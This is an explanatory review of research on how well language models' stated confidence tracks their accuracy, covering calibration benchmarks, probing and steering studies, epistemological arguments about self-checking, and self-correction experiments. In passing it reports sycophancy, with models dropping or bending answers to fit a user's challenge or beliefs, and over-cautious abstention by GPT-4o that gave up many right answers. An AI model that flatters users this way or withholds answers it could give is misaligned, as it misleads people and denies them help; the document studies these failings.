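ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions that they kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions were of four kinds: calculations, puzzles about physical objects, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not possibly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and claiming 25% each time would earn an average Brier score of 0.1875. Lower scores are better.

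| | Right | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Two models effectively tied on Brier score with the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The models' scores were slightly better, but by less than their own variation from run to run. The volunteer had a lower calibration error than any model. Both comparisons rest on one volunteer, who cannot represent people in general.

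Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, the Claude Opus models' Brier score, where lower is better, improved more than their accuracy alone would explain. A system that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% confidence scores 0.22, and one that is right 76% of the time and always states 76% scores 0.18. That is an improvement of 0.04, but the Opus score improved by 0.09. The rest came from better judgements of how likely each answer was to be right. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

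However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than any of the Gemini 2.5 models, even though it is newer. Almost all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether the answer was right. If it had claimed 50% every time, it would have scored 0.25, much better than its actual 0.367.

The best models mostly gave a confidence of 25% on the unknowable questions, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as harmless underconfidence. The wording of the options may instead have given away some of the answers, in which case the questions were not quite unknowable.

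### Other languages

A model's claims of certainty can be much less reliable in languages with little text to train on. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages. Seven of the models supplied both token probabilities and stated confidences:

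| | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, token probability | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The models were also only half as accurate in the African languages. Their AUROC of 0.54 there was barely better than chance, so their stated confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The calibration error of the stated confidences was 0.56, the same as for a model that always claims 91% confidence and is right 35% of the time.

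Grimbly considered a setup in which a model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If the model must not be wrong more often in an African language than in English, it can answer only 7.6% of the questions. With the same answers, it could answer 51% if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Adjusting the confidence scores reduced the calibration error of the token probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not change the share of questions the model could safely answer, because the ranking stayed the same.

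It is hard to say whether the models are worse at judging their own answers in these African languages or just find the questions harder. Even in English, confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones on the hardest tenth of questions, with an AUROC of 0.54. When Grimbly kept only English questions hard enough that the models were as inaccurate in English as in the African languages, the gap almost vanished. When he instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so this comparison does not settle the matter. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap.

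The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than these and may do better, but size alone did not help much in the African languages. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, where random guessing would give 25%.

### Chatbots in public use

Most chatbot users ask ordinary questions and never request a confidence percentage. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 such questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers by hand. Some questions were simple, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots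 sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

Mistakes like these are hard to catch with a confidence score. A chatbot may have good reason to be certain that a rule existed in England last year, but state the rule without the date or place that would make the statement true.

The test was also too small to give an error rate. A chatbot that answered all 22 questions correctly could still have an error rate of up to 13% (the 95% upper bound), and asking the same questions every day adds little evidence about other questions. Repeating them does show whether a chatbot's answers are consistent, and Full Fact found inconsistencies in a handful of cases.

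In another test, the charity Full Fact found chatbots spreading misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in Google's own tests. That is a fair objection if the test is meant to show what the public sees today. It also means that a measured error rate applies only to the version of the chatbot tested and the way it was used. Users often cannot tell which version they have.

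### What readers take from a confident answer

Readers mostly seem to trust confident wording rather than discount it, which makes an overconfident chatbot more harmful. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that users overestimate a model's accuracy because of the way it writes. Rathi and colleagues (2025), whose work Grimbly summarises, studied five widely spoken languages and found that models were often wrong when they expressed high certainty, and that people relied heavily on those expressions.

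## Do a model's statements of certainty reflect its internal state, and do they agree?

People who rely on a chatbot's "I'm certain" assume that the model is in a different state when it writes this than when it writes "perhaps". Researchers assume something similar when they write that a model is 75% confident in an answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers mean this literally, and not just that the next token has a certain probability or that they have a way to get useful numbers out of the model. Researchers apply the numbers to claims about the world, and many say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. Some add that a model could give well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person, which is a worry about honesty only if the model has some confidence of its own to misreport.

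### Do models have credences at all?

Keeling and Street treat a credence, or degree of belief, as a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and they allow that a computer could have one. The most promising argument that models have credences is that credences would explain the models' abilities. For example, a model can navigate a simulated place by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describe the layout. Credences about the layout would explain this, but so might a good grasp of the statistical patterns in language.

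Researchers have also trained *probes*, small separate programs that use a model's internal activity to predict, with better than chance accuracy, whether the sentence it is processing is true. Keeling and Street reply that a probe could be detecting something other than belief, such as desires that happen to correlate with the truth. They conclude that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

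Even if models have credences, the usual measurements could miss them. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, "Sydney" 0.2 and "Melbourne" 0.1. Whoever runs the model can change these numbers with a setting called *temperature*. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so Canberra gets 0.49/0.54, or about 91%. The model would then answer "Canberra" about 91% of the time instead of 70%, although the model is the same. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by keeping the temperature used in training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens.

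They are more doubtful about turning token probabilities into credences. They reject formulas like that of Hofweber and colleagues, which count only the ways of saying yes and no and leave out replies such as "probably" and "unsure". Nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", though these formulas may still be good approximations if such replies are rare. Rewording is a bigger problem, because "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can get different probabilities, and there is no obvious reason to call either one the model's credence.

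Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would have to be like for it to be useful to call it a belief. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic or the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
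- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. One well-known probe was over 80% accurate on simple facts, but its training sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had detected a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because other properties of sentences, such as "most Westerners believe this", are also fairly coherent.

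Herrmann and Levinstein argue that training a language model to predict the next token does not rule out its having beliefs. They say that sceptics who think it does confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and we came to track the truth, at least sometimes, because it helped us reproduce. Similarly, keeping track of which sentences are true might help a model to predict text.

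Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, are sceptical of models' statements of confidence in particular. They argue that when a model says how confident it is, "the answer is more text". They think models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do. (All three work for a company that promotes a rival kind of model.) The number is text, but a person's "I'm 90% sure" is also just speech. Experimenters can look inside the model to test the more important question of whether it produces the number from information about the particular answer it is giving.

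### Does confidence make a model abstain?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, in effect tested Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use by studying when models decline to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. At first the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, adjusted to improve its calibration. As a second measure of confidence, they separately asked each model to rate its answer from "no chance" to "almost certain". The models then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

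The token-based confidence from the first round predicted which questions OpenAI's GPT-4o would decline in the second. This confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%.

GPT-4o did not choose its abstentions very well, though. It got 637 questions right and 363 wrong when it had to answer, and 300 right and 134 wrong when it could abstain. So it gave up at least 337 right answers and had only 229 fewer wrong ones. The instructions may have made it too cautious, because they falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

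To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers intervened in Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could access. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations from 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and subtracted the average from 25 on which it did not. On 500 new questions, they then added this difference to the activations to raise the model's confidence, or subtracted it to lower it, a technique called *steering*. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

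Steering made the model more likely to answer without adding to its knowledge. From one extreme of steering to the other, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 14% of all questions to about 43%.

The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence. The researchers built the steering direction from the gap between favouring an answer and favouring abstention, so steering may partly push the model directly towards or away from abstaining. They also calculate that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting between abstaining and answering. But the model always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer, and measuring that shift is therefore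 close to measuring the choice itself.

The models' ratings of their own answers are better evidence, because the researchers collected them before abstaining was an option. In all four models, the ratings and token probabilities each helped to predict abstention after accounting for the other. The two measures were only loosely correlated (0.3 to 0.4), and the ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma showed no sign of better, hidden knowledge of which answers were right. A probe of its activations just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62.

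Models follow a stated confidence threshold only loosely. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose. But according to the rule they fitted to its behaviour, when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma almost never abstained when given the same instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

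### When does a model work out how confident it is?

A model that states its confidence as a percentage might make up the number when asked, or it might have already evaluated its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that the second explanation fits better. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model processes each token using only the text before it, so what it computes at the line break right after the answer can't depend on the request.

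Several interventions pointed to that line break:

1. Steering the activations there towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating. Steering at the very next token had no effect.
2. When the researchers replaced the activations for the answer with averages, the rating fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought it partly back.
3. Transplanting the line break's activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Transplants between two questions with high ratings didn't have this effect.
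4. With a shorter prompt, the researchers stopped the model from looking back at the line break when it was about to give its rating. This changed about 21% of the ratings. Stopping it from looking back at the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

The third test is the most convincing because it rules out the line break merely storing the content of the answer. In the fourth, most ratings stayed the same, so the line break is not the only route by which information reaches the rating. Similar patterns appeared in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and mostly in Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers.

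These results are evidence against the idea that a stated confidence is only an imitation of how people talk, but they do not show that it is accurate. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%, which Kumaran and colleagues take as a sign that the model makes a richer evaluation of its answer. Even so, the ratings were slightly worse than average token probability at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

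### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Even if a model evaluates its own answers, its stated confidence is often wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, suggest that the model has the right information but doesn't use it when it states a number. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the model's activations before it started writing. In one model, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the true share. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state when asked to rate its chances of being right without solving the problem.

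Each probe makes its prediction along a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence was below 0.04 in every layer, so they were almost at right angles.

Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to correct the model's stated confidence, steering it to match the probe's estimate for each question. On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error of one model, Mistral 7B, from 35 percentage points to 3.

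That is strong evidence that these models contain useful information about accuracy, but weaker evidence that they "know" when they are likely to be wrong, as Miao and Ungar put it. The probe learned from thousands of marked answers which activity goes with success, and it may have learned to recognise features of hard problems that the model never uses to judge itself, which would be accuracy without use in Herrmann and Levinstein's terms. Right angles also don't prove that two signals are unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are nearly at right angles, and activity along both can still rise and fall on the same questions.

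When models only rated their chances of solving a problem, the directions in their activations that separated high from low confidence and high from low accuracy were somewhat aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. Surprisingly, the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Being asked to solve the problem therefore seems to have been enough to cause the drop. They also note that larger models may behave differently.

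The best outward sign of confidence depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, hedging words and finally stated percentages. On worked mathematics problems, Miao and Ungar found stated confidence much better than token probability, which had a calibration error of at least 68 points in all three models. This is probably because written reasoning pushes the token probability of the final answer close to 1. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, after further training for calibration, stated confidence looks more like a reading of uncertainty already present in the model.

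### Confidences that add up to 300%

Researchers can also check a model's stated confidences against each other without access to its activations. If exactly one of four options is right, coherent credences in them add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open models about each option in turn, presenting it either as the model's own answer or as the user's. They measured confidence as a token probability for "true", as a percentage and in words from "very low" to "very high".

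The four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user.

This is partly excusable because the model rated each of the four options in a separate conversation, where it had apparently already given that option as its answer. For example, it rated "Sydney" after apparently answering "Sydney". A person who is usually right could coherently say in each case, "If that was my answer, it's probably right", and those four probabilities need not add up to 100%. But this works only if the earlier answer gives the person new information, and the model had the same question and the same information as when it supposedly answered.

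The models were also more confident in the same answer when it seemed to be their own:

| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Words, converted to numbers | 27 points | 22 points |

This extra confidence was unjustified, since calibration was worse when the answers appeared to be the models' own. The effect on percentage ratings was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared on mathematics problems and questions without listed options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking for a rating. This reduces overconfidence, but totals of 135% or more are still incoherent.

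### Rewording, negation and "Are you sure?"

A model's belief shouldn't depend on how a question is phrased. Grimbly's tests used one prompt to measure token probabilities and another to ask for an answer with a stated confidence. On the exam questions in African languages, the models chose the same option under both prompts only 73% of the time. In the rest, the two measures of confidence were about different answers. Meyer and colleagues' trivia test showed that rewording matters in English too.

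Negation is a stricter test, because confidence in a sentence and in its negation should add up to 100%. The probe failed on "Paris is not the capital of France", but the fault may lie with the probe, so this does not settle whether models pass the test. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative sentences about cities. If so, a model may have no single internal measure of truth to keep its answers to the two kinds of question consistent.

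Changing an answer under challenge, by contrast, can be reasonable. Suppose a chatbot answers "Canberra" with 95% confidence and the user asks, "Are you sure?" If this user asks that after every answer, the question is no evidence that the answer is wrong. If the user is three times as likely to ask it after a wrong answer as after a right one, the odds that the answer is right fall from 19 to 1 to 19 to 3, and the chatbot's confidence should fall to about 86%. Switching to "Sydney" would make sense only if the user were at least 19 times as likely to ask after a wrong answer. So a chatbot that switches after a bare "Are you sure?" either never had a credence of 95% or treats the question as extremely strong evidence.

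Models tend to adapt their answers to what users seem to believe, which is known as *sycophancy*. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophantic models should have been more confident in the user's answers. A model could still be both sycophantic and too trusting of its own answers, although these faults look like opposites. It could rate an answer too highly because the answer seems to be its own, and still abandon it when somebody objects. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require beliefs to be stable over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation.

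### Do models treat "know" and "believe" differently?

A system that says "I know this" should use the word "know" correctly. *Belief in the Machine* introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests this with 13,000 questions, and ran it on 15 models from 2024 or earlier. The questions were made by putting 1,000 sentences into 13 templates. Half of the sentences are true, and the other half are false versions made by slightly changing each true one.

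The simplest template is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes whether or not p is true. The models got 92.1% right when p was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary, they got 80.7% right.

KaBLE's designers also concluded that the models lacked a robust grasp of factivity, partly because the models did badly on some questions about nested knowledge, such as whether James knows that Mary knows that p. The designers also cited the models' accuracy in judging true sentences, which was 85.7% when the sentences appeared alone and 92.1% when they followed "I know that". They saw this difference as over-reliance on wording, but it can be read differently. If only truths can be known, a listener who trusts the speaker should be readier to accept p after hearing "I know that p". When p is false, the listener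 has to choose between trusting the speaker and trusting her own information, so the designers did not assume any correct answer in such cases.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, report that the 2025 version of the study found even capable models less likely to confirm a user's belief if it was false. They repeated the test on ten newer open models, using 18 ways of phrasing the belief. The models confirmed true beliefs more often than false ones by 28 percentage points after "I believe", 49 after "I am certain" and 50 after "I vaguely remember". After "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed to −14 points.

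When a user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident in a false sentence, the five largest models confirmed that the user had that level of confidence at least 73% of the time. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points.

Nguyen and Salim think the models were answering the wrong question, by checking whether p was true instead of whether the user believed it. They tested this by adding an instruction. The table shows how often the models were right when p was false:

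| The user says | No instruction | "Must fact-check" | "Don't fact-check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

Adding one sentence of instruction fixed most of the failure, so these models can usually tell a belief from a fact when the question is clear. They still got about one in five wrong, and more after the phrase "I vaguely remember". The test also covers only what models say about users' beliefs, so a model could get a perfect score and still be wrong about its own beliefs.

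### Which kinds of coherence do models achieve?

Current models meet the first standard, consistency, within a single short answer. "I know that it's Canberra, and I am not mistaken" is consistent no matter who says it. Models often fail this standard across conversations, because changing the prompt can change their answer to the same question.

The second standard rules out statements that are consistent but absurd to assert, such as "It's Sydney, but I don't believe it is". In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment, Gemma sometimes gave an answer and then rated it near the bottom of the scale. This sounds like such a statement, but Gemma had to answer every question, and someone who has to guess isn't asserting anything. Models come closer to meeting the standard when they are allowed to abstain, since they tend to withhold the answers they are less confident in. How close they come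 depends on the wording of the prompt, as Gemma's behaviour showed.

Models do worst on the third standard, that credences should obey the laws of probability. When a model chooses between four options in one prompt, its token probabilities for A, B, C and D add up to 100% only because researchers rescale them. When researchers ask about the options one at a time, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, the total can be two or three times too high. A user who hears "90%" from a chatbot could instead ask it to divide 100% among all the possible answers. If it would have given 90% to Canberra, 50% to Sydney, 40% to Melbourne and 20% to Perth, scaling those numbers to total 100% leaves Canberra with 45%.

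## Can a system find its mistakes by checking its own answers?

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask the chatbot to check it. Unless the chatbot runs a search or a calculation, it then judges the answer with the same knowledge and the same habits of reasoning that produced it. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who makes a similar kind of check. Her petrol gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think either that it is or that it isn't. She reasons like this:

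1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.
4. (After many days of this.) The gauge has been right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Hardly anyone thinks that Roxanne can find out in this way whether her gauge works. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her eyesight, gauge and generalising from past cases are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that every step of her reasoning is justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is more general. If a source can give you knowledge before you know that it is reliable, you can then learn that it is reliable just by using it. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

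You can apply the same reasoning to your own faculties. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010) gives an example in which someone holds up coloured cards. You see that the first looks red, conclude that it is red, and note that your colour vision worked. After enough cards, you conclude that you made no errors.

### Which step goes wrong?

One reply is to reject line 2, because Roxanne cannot know that the tank is full until she knows that the gauge is reliable. That is plausible for a petrol gauge, which she could test in other ways. But if every source needs testing first, she also has to test her eyesight, and whatever she tests it with, until she runs out of sources or reasons in a circle. One way out, considered in *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007), is that we may be rationally entitled to trust some sources without any evidence for them.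 The Encyclopedia objects that this seems to give us only a practical reason to trust them, since nobody could inquire into anything otherwise, and no reason to think that they are right.

By Nozick's sensitivity test, Roxanne does not know line 3, because she would still have believed that the gauge was right today if it had been wrong. Accepting the test means giving up closure, since she would know what the gauge reads and what is in the tank but not that the two match.

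Vogel argues that the reasoning fails at line 5, because nobody can use a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. Cohen finds it odd that a rule could establish its own perfect record but not its own reliability. He also imagines an oracle who says that any source that is right that many times in a row is reliable. Line 5 then follows from line 4 by deduction, so Vogel must either accept the conclusion or give up closure. Jonathan Weisberg proposes blocking any conclusion that the original evidence, here the gauge reading, does not support. But the reading alone doesn't support line 3 either, so Weisberg's rule stops the reasoning earlier than he intended.

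Cohen himself thinks that every step of the reasoning is acceptable but that it provides no new justification. Before looking at a card, you can suppose that it looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. You can do the same for every other colour. So you already have all the reason the cards could give you to think that your colour vision is accurate. This implies that people can have some justification for trusting their eyes before they have used them, and Cohen admits that this can seem like getting justification from nothing. Critics reply that a card's looking red can justify the belief that it is red only for someone to whom it does look red, not for someone who merely supposes that it does. Cohen's view is also harder to accept for the gauge, since Roxanne surely needs some experience of gauges before she may trust one.

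Titelbaum argues in *Tell Me You Love Me* that a test can support a claim only if the test could have counted against that claim. Roxanne's check fails this condition because she knows in advance that she will judge the gauge right whatever it reads. She could instead dip a stick into the tank, which might show that the gauge is wrong.

Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the gauge is always right and 50% likely that it shows one of five levels at random. A match between the gauge and the dipstick is then five times as likely with a good gauge as with a bad one, so three matches raise her confidence that the gauge is good from 50% to 125/126, or about 99%. A thousand readings without the dipstick leave it at 50%, because she would count every reading as a success with either kind of gauge.

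### Why an answer cannot vouch for itself

*Problems for Dogmatism* (White 2006) uses probability to make a related argument. Suppose you are 90% confident that the library is open today, and you ask a chatbot. It says "open" with probability 0.95 if the library is open and 0.2 if it is closed. It misleads you if it says "open" and the library is closed.

1. Before you ask, the chance that it will mislead you is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. So you are 98% confident that it won't.
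2. The chance that it says "open" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.875.
3. It says "open". The chance that the library is closed is now 0.02/0.875, or about 2.3%.

The chatbot's answer that the library is open raises your confidence that it is open from 90% to about 97.7%, but lowers your confidence that the chatbot isn't misleading you from 98% to about 97.7%. The second figure falls because the chatbot might have said "closed", in which case it could not have misled you into thinking the library was open, and its answer rules out that possibility.

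"It isn't misleading me" has the same form as local error-freedom, ¬(Bp ∧ ¬p), with "says" in place of "believes". So your confidence that you are not mistaken about p cannot come from noticing that you believe p. The three-line proof still holds, since someone who knows p can infer that she is not mistaken. White's argument is about the source of her confidence, which must be something other than the answer.

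White's opponents are *dogmatists*, who follow James Pryor in holding that if something looks like a hand to you, you are justified in believing it is one, unless you have a reason for doubt. They don't think you need an independent reason to rule out a fake. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* retells White's example against them. While you sleep, someone picks one of three cards at random to decide whether to replace your hands with fakes, leave them alone, or cut them off and leave stumps. Before you look, the chance that you don't have fake hands is 2/3. When you wake and see what look like hands, you can rule out stumps, and the chance that you don't have fake hands falls to 1/2.

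Dogmatists have several replies:

- Nico Silins accepts the arithmetic but denies that it shows what your justification *rests* on. You can't be justified in believing that you see a hand without also being justified in believing that you exist, yet your existence is not your reason for believing in the hand. Moretti objects that this doesn't explain why your confidence that the hand is not a fake has to be the higher of the two.
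- Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, change the logic. As *Intuitionistic probability and the bayesian objection to dogmatism* explains, White's result holds in classical probability theory but fails in a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every claim is either true or false.
- Moretti argues that the evidence is the experience of a hand and not the belief "this looks like a hand to me". A fake would make that belief true, but the experience represents a real hand, so it counts against a fake.

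Moretti's reply may be right about ordinary seeing. But he agrees with White that if you also believe that something looks like a hand to you, you should become less confident that it isn't a fake. Anyone who checks a source attends to this kind of fact, such as the gauge's reading or the chatbot's answer, so the argument still applies to checking.

### What a check has to add

Suppose that 10% of a system's answers are wrong. If the checker shares every error, it passes all the wrong answers along with the right ones, and 10% of the answers that pass are still wrong. Now suppose that the checker misses 20% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 wrong ones and 855 right ones pass, so the error rate among them is 20/875, or about 2.3%. (These are the library's numbers again, with passing the check in place of saying "open".)

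If further checkers have the same rates and their mistakes are independent, the errors disappear quickly:

| Checks passed | Wrong answers left | Right answers left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 772 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 733 | 0.02% |

To be 95% confident that all 100 answers in a list are right, a system needs an error rate of about 0.05%. Four such checks would be enough, though they would also reject nearly a fifth of the right answers. But if the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first, the error rate stays at 2.3% no matter how many times the system repeats the check.

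Different models' judgments are far from independent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, reports that nine frontier models acting as judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. It also reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of competition mathematics problems. Keeping only the answers it accepted would reduce an error rate of 10% to about 4.3%. In another test, where the wrong answers had been deliberately corrupted, a specialised checker accepted only 2.0% of them but rejected 39.2% of the right answers.

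### Models that check themselves without help

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews and revises its answer without outside feedback. Doubts about whether this works go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems and answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could correct some wrong answers, but it could not tell which answers were wrong. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they also used the answer key to decide when to stop.

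Newer models do better, though how much better depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several tasks, including SAT problems, which ask for a way of assigning "true" and "false" to letters so that a logical formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because one can just put it into the formula. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have no such shortcut. The last two columns follow from their figures:

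| Task | Model | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 93% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 35% | 16% | 27% |

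On the SAT problems, the models were checking their answers. They corrected most of the wrong ones and kept nearly all the right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek abandoned 63% of its right answers and fixed only 17% of its wrong ones. Its score still rose by almost half, because it started with over six times as many wrong answers as right ones. The test's makers had also chosen questions that leading models got wrong, so a model that drops its first answer for any reason may well move to a better one. A user who saw only the rise in accuracy could easily conclude that the model had learned to spot its errors.

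*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, found that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one did. The paper suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and so harder for it to correct. If so, self-checking would become less effective as models become more trustworthy.

Easy checks are rarer with images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh conversation. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. At that rate, even a checker that accepted every right answer would only reduce a 10% error rate to 7.3% among accepted answers.

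Each of the six models was also more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models. The odds were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high, even though the researchers didn't tell the model whose answer it was judging. So the cause cannot just be that models are more likely to accept answers presented as their own. A model accepts its own errors because it would make them again. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again from scratch, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases.

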